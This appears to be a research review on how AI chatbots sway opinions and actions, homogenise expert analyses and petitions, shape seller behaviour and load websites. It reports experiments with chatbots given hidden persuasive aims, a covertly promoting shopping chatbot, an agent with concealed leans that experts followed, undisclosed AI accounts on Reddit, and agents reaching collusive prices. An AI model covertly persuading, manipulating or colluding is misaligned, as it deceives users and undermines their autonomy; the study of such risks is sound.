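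The million people moved would be split between the two sides, because the chatbot argued against basic income with 903 people and in favour of it with 519. If both groups moved by one point, most of the movement would cancel out, leaving a net shift of about 270,000 people per 100 million against the policy. A provider with a political aim would push everyone in the same direction, but this would not change the votes of users who already agreed. The projection also leaves out spillovers, such as users repeating an argument to friends, because the experiment did not measure them.

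These results bear on the rent-control example, where each answer would have to move its reader by one point on a hundred-point scale to change 10,000 votes. The chatbot moved the people it argued with by 0.094 points on a five-point scale, or about 2.4 points on a hundred-point scale, with an interval from almost zero to 4.7. One slightly favourable answer should have less effect than a few deliberate arguments, though its reader did ask about the policy. The interval includes both the assumed effect of 0.2 points and the worrying effect of one point, so even an experiment of this size cannot distinguish between them.

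### Large effects when the chatbot argues openly

Current AI models are highly persuasive when they argue openly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a series of experiments on British policy questions that compared AI models with human persuaders in text conversations with a median length of 14 minutes. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research. The models still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters on a hundred-point scale, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers.

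The advantage seems to come from the amount of information. The models wrote 294 words per message and the debaters 54. When the researchers held a model to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the model did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. This helps to explain why covert persuasion is weak, since a chatbot that must avoid suspicion cannot make many claims. In the basic-income experiment, the sentences naming the policy came to a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 per open conversation.

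Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months. Among those who responded, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. In another experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a canvasser raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

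Effects also faded in a trial that Velez and colleagues ran before their main experiment. Whenever a user brought up social media, the chatbot either argued that it is good for mental health or gave a balanced account. This trial is the closest of these experiments to the slant a chatbot might show in ordinary use, because the user raised the subject and the chatbot only slanted its reply. But the slant was strong, and the researchers paid people to discuss the subject.

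| Experiment | First effect | Later effect | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration (Chen and colleagues) | 0.363 scale points | 0.206 after five weeks | 57% |
| Social media (Velez and colleagues) | 0.17 standard deviations | 0.10 after three weeks | 58% |
| Social media, same users | 0.17 standard deviations | 0.03 after nine weeks | 16% |
| British policies (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 12.9 points | 1.9 after five to ten months | 14% |

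A projection for an election therefore has to account for when the conversations take place. A conversation in the last week of a campaign may affect the vote several times as much as one in the spring.

### From opinions to actions

A chatbot might change people's actions as well as their opinions. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models urge 14,779 British adults to support one of eight real causes, such as nuclear disarmament. Participants could then sign a real petition on a separate website, which required their name and email address. The conversations, which lasted about seven minutes on average, raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

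Versions of the chatbot that changed opinions more did not reliably produce more signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second. With so few versions, a moderate correlation is still possible, but other results also suggest a weak link. Prompting the model to give information about the issue worked well for changing opinions but was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. The chatbot changed opinions mainly among people who did not yet support the cause, and increased signing mainly among people who already did.

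This matters for the one-point projection because it rests on people's stated opinions. A chatbot that reminded supporters of a policy to sign, donate or vote could change the outcome without changing anyone's opinion, and the basic-income experiment would not have measured that effect.

### Counting manipulative replies does not predict the effect

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) tested whether a provider could estimate persuasion from a model's outputs alone. The Google DeepMind study included nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro. The model had instructions to use manipulative techniques in one condition, and only a hidden goal and an instruction not to deceive in another. A comparison group read one-sided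 information cards instead.

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative technique when the model was instructed to use them, compared with 8.8% when it was not. The two versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their beliefs or took action. In finance and health, the manipulative version was more effective on some outcomes but not on others. Appeals to fear and guilt may backfire, since they were associated with less change in belief, while disparaging an outside group was associated with more. These are correlations within conversations and may have other causes.

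Results did not carry over well between settings. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on supplements, perhaps partly because the comparison group's supplement cards were unusually persuasive. Of 24 comparisons between India and one of the other two countries, 22 showed a significant difference. Counting manipulative replies can still reveal behaviour that a provider wants to remove, and Akbulut and colleagues regard manipulation as wrong even when it fails. But the count cannot replace a measurement of the effect per exposure.

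### Do survey experiments overstate the risk?

Applying these results to every user would overstate the total effect. Multiplying the open conversation's 21 percentage points by 100 million users would give 21 million people affected, but hardly any of those users would have had such a conversation.

On the index, the open effect was about ten times the covert one. Exposure accounts for a factor of two, since the chatbot argued with only about half of the covert arm. The remaining factor of five must come from weaker messages and from fading, because the researchers measured the open effect within minutes and the covert effect up to eight weeks after a mention. Among people whose conversations gave the chatbot an opening to raise the topic in the 24 hours before the final survey, the estimated effect on those exposed was 0.14 standard deviations, twice the overall figure. If that estimate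 is right, fading explains a factor of about two and weaker messages explain most of the rest. This split is only a rough guide, because these people selected themselves by what they chose to talk about.

Political conversations also make up a small share of chatbot use. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that, in one week of September 2026, about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude involved elections or voting and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* reports that only 3% of political conversations end in advice.

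Such percentages make exposure look rarer than it is, because they measure the share of conversations, while projecting the effect requires the share of users. The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, but those conversations reached 60% of users. If 0.5% of conversations concern elections and each user has 100 conversations during a campaign, about 40% of users would have at least one about elections if these were distributed randomly. The true share is probably lower because people who follow politics account for many of these conversations. Their views also tend to be the hardest to change.

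Exposure also rises around elections. Free Systems found that the political share of conversations rose by about 20% in states with primaries in May. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were recommending candidates before the November midterms. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Democratic voter in Los Angeles who asked Claude how to help stop the Republican candidate for mayor. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over another challenger. That may have been sound tactical advice, but if thousands of voters with the same aim got the same answer, it could decide which candidate reached the second round.

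In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the strong persuasive effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world. Someone would surely have noticed if chatbots were moving whole electorates by 20 points, but a one-point shift could go unnoticed because an ordinary opinion poll has a margin of error of about three points and many other things influence voters at the same time.

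### Could one topic and eight weeks understate it?

The topic probably made persuasion easier. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and because it fits into conversations about work and money. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on their platform, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%. They would expect a smaller effect on a more divisive issue.

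Participants received $4 for each week with at least ten conversations, which gave the chatbot more chances to persuade them than ordinary use might. But the consent form warned them that they might encounter persuasive material, which may have made them more guarded.

The experiment's length is a more serious limit. Seven weekly surveys showed no sign of a growing effect, but the researchers cancelled a follow-up planned for four weeks after the end, so nobody knows whether the small shift lasted. Eight weeks may also be too short for people to come to rely on an assistant that knows them well. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people asked a model for advice every day for five days, and those with a personalised model came to differ from the rest in how they sought advice and shared information. If personalisation leads people to ask for more advice over the years, exposure will grow even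 if each answer is no more persuasive.

A determined company could go further than the researchers did by training a model to persuade, rather than just instructing it to, or by steering which sources the model finds. Velez and colleagues note that a more forceful effort would be easier to detect, and that outside auditors could look for it by sending the same prompts repeatedly and watching for changes.

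The best evidence that covert influence can be strong comes from a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book to receive, and secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. With a search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one. With a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did. With a chatbot instructed to promote them, 61.2% did. With a chatbot instructed to promote them and hide that it was doing so, 40.7% did, and people scored under 10% on a measure of how well they identified the promoted books.

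A hidden aim does not by itself make persuasion weak. The shoppers had asked for a recommendation, had no firm preference among unfamiliar books and could act at once. The covert chatbot in the basic-income experiment had to wait for an opening and then argue against a view the user already held. Choosing an e-book is a low-stakes decision, so these results may not extend to choosing a mortgage or voting. But they suggest that nudges add up most readily where people ask a chatbot to choose for them. Any one of the chatbot's recommendations would pass review, since most of the books are reasonable choices.

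Hiding that a speaker is an AI is different from hiding its aim. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot that claimed to be human was no more persuasive than one that said it was an AI. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) examines the tactics of undisclosed AI accounts that argued with Reddit users in a field experiment its researchers later abandoned. Such accounts can argue at length because readers of a debate expect arguments, whereas an assistant with a hidden aim has to keep its arguments short to seem neutral.

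### Agents that raise topics themselves

In all of this, the user's choice of subject has been the main limit on exposure. An agent that sends a morning briefing or suggests things to do can raise a subject itself. The basic-income experiment gives a first indication of the possible effect, since its daily digest and suggested topics raised exposure from a third to 60% in three weeks. Velez and colleagues estimate that reaching the same level without them would have taken 11 more weeks.

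If an agent exposed every user and the effect on those exposed stayed at 2 points, the projection for 100 million users would double to two million people. Raising the topic more often with each person might add little. Users whose earlier conversations suggested many openings for the topic had 1.87 persuasive conversations, against 0.78 for those with few openings, but their views moved no further. Both numbers are small, however, and an agent might raise a subject every day, so this result may not hold at that frequency.

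Full conversations would cause the larger change. At 21 points each, open conversations would have to reach only about 5% of users to match eight weeks of covert mentions to everyone. If the conversations took place five weeks before a vote and their effects faded as in Chen and colleagues' experiment, they would have to reach about 8%. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns already trying something similar, using AI systems that text voters to hear their views and sometimes to persuade them.

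People can ignore a text message, and many would mute an assistant that kept bringing up politics. In the basic-income experiment, participants rated the open conversation as far more biased than the control group rated its chat about autumn. The risk is greater when an agent has a good reason to raise the subject, such as when it reminds a user of a registration deadline and offers to explain what is on the ballot. Nobody has yet run the eight-week experiment with such an agent, so the share of users who would accept the offer is unknown. The total depends on that share more than on anything else.

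## The same advice from every copy of a model

When most biologists take one model's advice on which of two sound methods to use, their field loses variety, and any weakness in that method affects much of its work. Researchers call such reliance on one shared system algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farms that grow a single crop. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan set out the theory in 2021 with an example of two firms that hire from the same pool. Each firm can rank candidates with its own staff or with a shared algorithm that is more accurate. If both use the algorithm, the first firm takes the top candidate and the second takes the next one from the same list, which contains the same mistakes. The second firm's staff would have made different mistakes and might have spotted someone the algorithm ranked too low. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that the two firms together can hire weaker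 candidates when both use the algorithm, even though each firm gains by using it.

When employers use the same screening model, applicants can lose more than the employers do. Suppose each of ten employers wrongly rejects 20% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same good applicant is about one in ten million. If all ten use one model that judges an applicant the same way every time, 20% of good applicants get no interview anywhere. A shared model with half the error rate would still shut out 10%. An auditor who looked at only one of the original ten employers would see 20% of good applicants wrongly rejected, whether the employers' mistakes were independent or shared.

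### Whether experts follow advice on matters of judgement

Advice reduces variety only if people take it. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026), in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, tested this with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of actions. The participants spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, analysing data from a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative's board was deciding whether to expand or close an advisory service, and would expand it if the service raised productivity by about 3% to 4%.

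The participants had to make four choices on the way, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists along with the final recommendation:

- measure yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost;
- compare how farms changed after joining the service, or compare farms with and without it after adjusting for other differences;
- estimate the effect for enrolled farms, or for the whole membership;
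- count every farm equally, or give more weight to farms that produce more.

All of these options are defensible. But each choice could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, enough to push it across the board's threshold, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026).

A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each participant and each choice, and the participants did not know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to stay honest, leave the data alone and change its view if the data clearly contradicted it.

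Across the four choices, participants picked the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Participants who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed.

More experience, education or self-rated skill did not reliably protect people. That seems to conflict with *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), in which 20 professionals used one agent for a data-science task. People who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid solutions, and experts more often broke the task up and checked the agent's output. The two results are compatible if expertise mainly helps people catch mistakes, since experts would find no mistake in a defensible choice.

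Afterwards, 77% of the participants repeated the AI agent's arguments when they explained their choices, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, and more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. People behaved in much the same way before AI. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes an experiment in which the asking price of a house influenced estate agents as heavily as students, though the estate agents largely denied it and the students admitted it. In a research field, readers of the finished papers therefore could not tell from the explanations how many of the papers relied on the same adviser.

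The participants had no personal stake in the fictional cooperative, and the agent actively argued for its option. A scientist who has spent ten years measuring crop yields would probably give way less often. The researchers also registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had begun. The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 points, which chance might explain (p = 0.069). But the leans could also influence the recommendation through the choice of methods. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or close the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

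### What one lean would do to 1,000 analyses

The coin flips assigned each lean to about half the agents, so the 50 analyses stayed varied as a group. A released model, however, has the same defaults for everyone.

Suppose 1,000 research teams each choose between methods A and B, and would split evenly without AI. Some of them use a model that always leans towards A, and follow it 86% of the time. Then

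share choosing A = 0.5 + 0.36 × share of teams using the model

| Teams using the model | Teams choosing A | Teams choosing B | Chance that two teams choose alike | Chance that ten studies all use A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 500 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 34% | 622 | 378 | 53% | 0.9% |
| 80% | 788 | 212 | 67% | 9% |
| All | 860 | 140 | 76% | 22% |

The second row is close to the present situation in quantitative social science. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that regular use of coding agents among the researchers it surveyed rose from 20% in March 2026 to 40% in October. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), which describes the March survey, reports that 86% of the people who used coding agents used Claude Code. If that share has held, about 34% of researchers now use it. Users of other agents may get the same advice, or the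 opposite.

Even with 80% of teams on one model, 212 analyses would use method B, which is plenty to compare the two methods. The loss matters more on questions few teams study. If ten teams work on a question, the chance that none of them tries method B rises from about one in a thousand to about one in eleven.

Shared advice reduces variety much more across several choices than on a single one. Four choices with two options each give 16 combinations, and without AI about 63 of the 1,000 teams would use each combination. If 800 teams use the model and decide separately on each choice whether to follow it, about 450 teams end up with the same combination, and about 13 choose the opposite option on all four.

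The average result moves too. If method A gives estimates two points higher than method B, and nobody knows which is right, an even split puts the average halfway between them. With 788 teams using A, the average is about 0.6 points higher than with an even split, and the results agree more closely. The answer would look more certain to a reader, although the teams have no better evidence. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that the researchers behind the trial warn of this kind of false consensus.

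### Whether copies of a model choose alike

All of this assumes that the model always recommends the same method. If it recommends method A in a share q of conversations, the share of its users who choose A is 0.14 + 0.72q. A model that recommends each method half the time leaves its users evenly split, which would increase variety in a field where 90% of researchers already use A.

Some evidence suggests that coding agents vary a good deal. In an earlier project, 73 human teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces support for social policy. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 20 times each on this task, without human intervention. Claude Code tried an average of 53 statistical models per run and Codex 18, compared with 16 for a sample of the human teams. They conclude that Codex matched the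 variety of human methods and Claude Code exceeded it. The agents' estimates were mostly close to the human ones.

Gao and Xiao ran a similar experiment, which Ciprian describes in *150 Claude Code Agents Got the Same Data. They Produced Different Results*. They gave 150 agents identical data, hypotheses and instructions, but the agents still reached substantially different results because they made different reasonable choices. An earlier study found the same for 164 human teams.

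An agent can fit many statistical models per run and still strongly favor a particular choice, though. Codex used ordinary least squares, the most common kind of regression, in 95% of its runs, and almost never used the main alternative for yes-or-no outcomes. Claude Code used each method in 70% of its runs. Both agents also differed from the human teams in the same direction on one outcome, a scale combining several survey questions. Alizadeh and colleagues suspect that both agents tend to build the scale from a more uniform set of questions than people do. If so, researchers would not avoid this tendency by switching from one company's agent to the other's.

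Agents may vary less when they face a narrow decision in a shared setting. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that harmless quirks of single agents might compound into bad outcomes overall. According to the summary of that paper's experiments in 冷眸's *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (2026), agents built on the same base model varied little in key decisions, and in a simulated market they could reach collusive prices through public signals without contacting one another. Evaluators therefore have to measure q separately for each important choice, since a model can vary widely on one and hardly at all on another.

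### More similar petitions on Change.org

The clearest evidence from a live product comes from the petition website Change.org. In 2023 it added a tool that turns a short description of a cause into a draft petition, using the same model and hidden prompt for every user. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.5 million petitions from 2022 to 2024. The United States, Britain and Canada had full access to the tool eleven weeks before Australia, so changes in Australia over those weeks show roughly what would have happened elsewhere without it. The researchers estimate that people used the tool to write over half the petitions in the countries that had it.

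To measure homogeneity, they used an embedding model, which turns each petition into a list of 3,072 numbers. Texts with similar wording and meaning get similar lists. The researchers then compared every petition with every other one from the same country and week by calculating the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The cosine is 1 if the lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The average over all pairs is the mean pairwise similarity:

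mean pairwise similarity = 2 / (N(N − 1)) × Σ cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)

where N is the number of petitions, vᵢ and vⱼ are the lists for two of them, and the sum counts each pair once. A week with 3,000 petitions has about 4.5 million pairs.

The average was 0.240 before the tool. Access to the tool raised it by 0.056 (95% confidence interval 0.049 to 0.063), or 23%. The median petition, which had been 110 words long, grew by about 54 words. Verbs such as "implement" and "establish" became much more common in titles, where the most common verbs had been "stop" and "let".

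Independent raters scored petitions written with access to the tool nearly a standard deviation higher on both writing quality and persuasiveness. But the share that reached ten signatures did not improve, and the share that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, with an interval from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 1.3.

Corpus and colleagues suggest three reasons why outcomes did not improve. The drafts may be polished but less specific, readers may suspect that a machine wrote them, and petition writers may feel less attached to them and share them less. All three could apply even if the petitions did not resemble one another. The study found that petitions became more similar, but it does not show that this similarity kept outcomes from improving.

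It did find a loss that no reviewer could see in a single petition. Well-written petitions tended to attract more support before the tool was introduced, but afterwards this link weakened or reversed. Good writing had probably been a sign of the author's effort, and it is a weaker sign when anyone can produce it in minutes.

The 0.056 is the effect of access to the tool, and scaling it to full adoption is risky because similarity is measured between pairs of petitions. If half of all authors use the tool, only a quarter of pairs consist of two AI-written petitions. If only those pairs become more similar, full adoption would raise average similarity by four times as much, or 0.224. If pairs with one AI-written petition also get half the extra similarity, full adoption would only double the effect, to 0.112.

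### What an average similarity misses

The average similarity between pairs of texts can hide clusters of near-identical texts. If every pair in a collection of 100 texts has a similarity of 0.3, the average is 0.3. The average is also 0.3 for ten groups of ten identical texts with a similarity of 0.23 between groups, although that collection contains only ten different texts. An evaluator who also reported how many texts have a near-duplicate would notice the difference.

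Embeddings also reflect both style and substance. Petitions for quite different things can have more similar embeddings if they are written in the same official tone, and the average does not show whether authors have stopped raising unusual causes. The number depends on the embedding model too, so there is little point in comparing a value of 0.296 from one model with a value from another.

A more direct way to compare analyses is the Jaccard similarity, which Alizadeh and colleagues calculated over 174 possible decisions. It is the number of decisions that two analyses share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If one analysis includes decisions a, b and c and the other includes a, b and d, they share two out of four, so their similarity is 0.5. The measure counts every decision equally, even though one may change the result far more than the others.

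An evaluator concerned about shared mistakes needs to compare models' errors, but differences in question difficulty can make those errors look more related than they are. *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) examined many models' answers to 27,842 test questions. The median agreement between models, after allowing for chance, was 0.498. That is high enough to suggest a strong monoculture, but most of the agreement came from hard questions that many models got wrong and easy ones that many got right. Once Zinner also allowed for how hard each question was, the median correlation was −0.018. In a newer test of ten models, a small correlation remained between models from different families.

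This lowers the estimated risk only partly, because users who all receive a wrong answer to a hard question still share a mistake, whatever caused it. But if human advisers would have failed on the same questions, the model has added little harm. The high error correlations between models in other studies are therefore hard to interpret without data on the errors of the people the models replace. Zinner also found that models' failures hardly clustered by company, so buying advice from three companies does not guarantee three independent opinions.

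### Sellers who write for shopping agents

If many shoppers rely on agents that make similar choices, sellers have a reason to write their listings for those agents. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, looked for signs of this in more than six million product listings on Etsy. A mecha-nudge is a change in how a choice is presented that influences AI agents without making the choice harder for people. For example, a seller might add "high customer satisfaction" to a page that already displays its reviews.

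The researchers had GPT-5-mini act as a shopping agent that selected or passed over listings. They trained a small model to predict those decisions, once with the listing's text and once without it. The improvement in prediction from reading the text is the listing's usable information, measured in bits. If the agent selects half of all listings, a prediction without the text is no better than a coin toss, with an uncertainty of 1 bit. Text that allowed a predictor to be 90% sure, and right 90% of the time, would leave an uncertainty of 0.47 bits, so it would contain 0.53 bits of usable information.

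Listings created after ChatGPT's release contained 0.143 bits more information than earlier ones, over 40% of the largest increase possible. A human study found little or no change in how informative the listings were to people. The rise faded during the following year and resumed in late 2024, when ChatGPT gained a search function that could read live listings. The spread of AI-written text did not explain the rise, which was absent in categories like art, where buyers care whether a seller uses AI. Listings with more of this information also had more reviews, a rough sign of sales, but only after ChatGPT's release.

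Sellers may not have done this deliberately, since they may have copied successful competitors. The comparison is also observational, and GPT-5-mini's decisions are not real purchases. The study does not show that sales have moved to fewer sellers, because more usable information makes an agent's decision easier to predict whether the agent buys or rejects the product.

It does suggest that a bias measured before release may not last, because the listings the model reads will change in response to it. Frey and Ethayarajh also cite experiments in which agents were more susceptible than people to nudges designed for people. A sales pitch works on some customers and irritates others, but wording that sways one copy of a model will probably sway most of the others, so it is more worth the effort to find.

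### When convergence is a gain

People also converge when they all learn the right answer. In the trial with the farming cooperative, 11 further analysts worked without AI. IT之家 reports that 55% of their analyses had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent, and that they took a median of 90 minutes instead of 65. The 55% is only six analyses, and 新智元 reports that the 11 chose to work without AI, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways. Still, the agent plausibly prevented real errors, and variety that comes from coding errors is not worth keeping.

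Within the same hour, the agent therefore seems to have both corrected people's mistakes and decided matters of taste for them. An evaluator can tell these effects apart by reversing the advice. If people reach the same answer whichever option the agent favours, the evidence is probably leading them there. In the trial, they mostly reached whichever answer the coin had picked, so if every copy of the model had favoured the same option on those four choices, people would have agreed without being any more accurate.

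Reversing the advice requires an experiment, but rerunning an agent takes only computing time. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) deals with a related problem in statistics. An agent usually looks at the data before it decides which analysis to report, and this generally makes the reported p-value invalid even if the agent describes its method accurately. A human analyst cannot forget the data and choose again, but a researcher can rerun the agent from the same starting point. Repeated runs would show how often it picks another defensible method. An agent that picks the same method even when the data favour the alternative is choosing out of habit.

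Observable outcomes are a better guide than ratings of quality. Raters preferred the petitions written with AI access, but the public did not support them more.

It also matters whether people act on each answer separately or combine the answers. Suppose 100 analysts working alone would each miss the true effect by about 10 points, in independent directions. If they all use the same model, each misses by only about 3 points, but all in the same direction. A farmer who relies on a single analysis is much better off if the analyst used the model. A board that averages all 100 analyses is worse off if the analysts used it, because the average would be wrong by about 3 points instead of about 1.

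## Automated requests and shared resources

Advice mostly affects the people who take it, but automated requests can also harm people who never use AI. As the queue formula shows, the small museum's other visitors experience most of the delay that agents add to its busy server.

### From one question to the load on a website

Suppose someone asks an AI model which museums in their town open on Mondays. The load on the museum's website builds up in four steps:

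1. The model sends a query to a search engine, which returns a list of pages from its index. This puts no load on the museum, because the search engine's crawler read the site earlier.
2. The service's fetcher, a program that downloads pages for the model, requests the pages that look useful.
3. If a request fails, the fetcher may try again. Some fetchers also send several requests for the same page at once.
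4. The service may keep a copy of the page and answer later questions from it. The museum's server then receives no further request until the service discards the copy.

*Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of ChatGPT and Claude in which a single question could trigger 10 to 40 fetches. A person with the same question might open two or three pages. However, the fetches may go to many different sites, so a given site might receive only one of them.

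### Crawling for training, crawling for search and fetching for a user

AI companies read websites for three purposes. Training crawlers collect text for future models, and nobody is waiting for the result. Index crawlers collect pages for a search engine and return regularly to keep its index current. User fetchers request a page because someone has just asked a question. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon each run separate, named bots for these purposes. A website can therefore allow one and refuse another. An agent that works through an ordinary browser uses none of these names.

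Crawling and fetching also grow for different reasons. Crawling depends on how many companies crawl, how many pages a site has and how often the crawlers return. If a model's users doubled overnight, fetching would roughly double but crawling would stay the same. Only fetching consists of single actions by copies of a model, since crawlers are mostly conventional programs that follow links. Evidence about crawlers therefore shows how easily websites become overloaded, but not how much load a model's release will add.

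Most of the evidence is about crawlers. *Why we're rethinking cache for the AI era*, by Wildani and Ahmad, reports data from Cloudflare, a company that delivers web pages on behalf of many sites. Bots with a single purpose mostly collect training data, with search a distant second. But fetching pages for users is catching up. It grew more than 15-fold during 2025, according to another Cloudflare figure cited by Chen and colleagues.

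### Why automated reading costs more than human reading

Large websites keep copies of popular pages in caches, which are servers close to readers. If a cache holds the page, the reader gets it quickly and the main data centre does no work. If it doesn't (a cache miss), it has to request the page from the main data centre, which is slower and more expensive.

Caches work well because people tend to read the same pages. Engineers tune caches by studying human behaviour, as Mouzeli (2025) points out in a talk that uses Wikimedia's as an example. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has two main data centres and five caching centres. These centres can absorb sudden spikes in human traffic, but crawlers request any address they find, including pages that hardly anyone reads. The Signpost (2025) reports Wikimedia's complaint that crawlers even scrape its bug tracker and code review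 platform.

Bots accounted for 35% of Wikimedia's page views but 65% of its most expensive traffic, according to *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* (Petrillo and Müller). If expensive traffic came only from page views, the average bot view would have caused about 3.4 times as much of it as the average human view. This estimate is rough because bots also use other access points. The percentages date from spring 2025 and cover all bots, whether or not they work for AI companies. *Mining the commons* (Khattar and Kostakis, 2026) still used the 65% figure, but the present share could be quite different.

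Bots can also make the cache less useful to human visitors. Suppose the museum's site has 10,000 pages, its cache holds 500, and visitors nearly always want the same 500. A crawler that reads the whole site causes about 9,500 misses. Many caches make room for a new page by dropping the one requested least recently. A fast enough crawler therefore replaces the popular pages with obscure ones, and the next visitors have to wait for the main server.

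In *Rethinking Web Cache Design for the AI Era*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested how AI traffic affects caching on a prototype modelled on Wikimedia's system. They concluded that even modest amounts of AI traffic make a cache much less efficient. According to Chen and colleagues' summary of the results, the share of requests that missed the cache doubled when AI traffic reached 25% of requests, and tripled at 100%.

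The main server's work grows faster than the miss rate because the total number of requests also rises. If AI requests are added to human ones and make up 25% of the total, there are a third more requests than before. If the miss rate also doubles, the main server receives about 2.7 times as many requests as before.

The effect in live use seems to be smaller. Wildani and Ahmad compared hit rates on one of Cloudflare's caches with and without AI crawlers. They describe a clear drop but call the impact "still relatively limited". Their early experiments also suggest that a better rule for choosing which pages to remove from the cache could give human readers the same hit rate with or without AI traffic. If so, some of the harm comes from cache designs that engineers can replace.

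A bot's own record may not show the damage it does. *Beyond Bot Labels* (2026), a study of e-commerce logs, notes that a bot can find most of its pages in the cache while the few it adds push out pages that shoppers want. The researchers therefore ranked visits by the cache misses that shoppers suffered afterwards. They then compared two ways of choosing which visits to keep out of the cache, with the same volume of requests excluded each time. Choosing the most damaging visits achieved 93% of the benefit of choosing visits by known crawler names, while the crawler-name method affected 47 times as many visits. A small number of heavy visits can therefore account for much of the harm.

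### How AI search services treat websites

Chen and colleagues tested how AI services fetch web pages that users ask about. They set up two websites with identical content, one behind Cloudflare and one connected directly to the internet. Every page contained a secret code, and every address had a tag identifying the service under test. They gave a model an address and asked it to quote the code. A correct answer showed that the service had read the page, and the server's log recorded how often the service had requested it.

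The tests ran from September to November 2026, usually with at least three runs per condition. The main results cover the developer versions of OpenAI's, Anthropic's and xAI's services.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per question (median) | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Requested robots.txt | No | Yes | None identified |
| Requests after a temporary error and an instruction to wait ten seconds | 3–4 | 1 | 5–7, overlapping |
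| Redirects followed in an endless loop | 1 | 9 | 57–77 |
| Delay before a changed page appeared in answers | About 30 minutes or more | A day or more | A day or more |

The file robots.txt lists which parts of a site automated visitors may read. Anthropic's fetcher had requested the file within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. Chen and colleagues report that OpenAI's and xAI's fetchers never requested it, and conclude that the two companies do not honour it. However, the test sites allowed every visitor, so no service read a forbidden page during the study. The conclusion is also less certain for xAI, because its fetcher identifies itself as an ordinary browser and a request for robots.txt carries no identifying tag.

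OpenAI says robots.txt may not apply when a person starts the fetch. The standard is open to this reading because it sets rules for crawlers and doesn't mention fetches made on a user's behalf. But even crawlers comply inconsistently. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 study which found that scrapers complied less as the rules became stricter, and that AI search crawlers rarely checked the file.

An overloaded server can also send a Retry-After message, which tells a client how long to wait before trying again. No service waited the requested ten seconds and then retried, but the services put very different loads on the server. Anthropic's fetcher did not retry at all, which is the easiest outcome for a struggling site. OpenAI's did not retry after a "too many requests" error, but retried early after a "service unavailable" error. xAI's sent its usual burst of requests in both cases. It is therefore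 correct that no service obeys Retry-After, but this finding makes Anthropic's fetcher seem more of a burden than it is.

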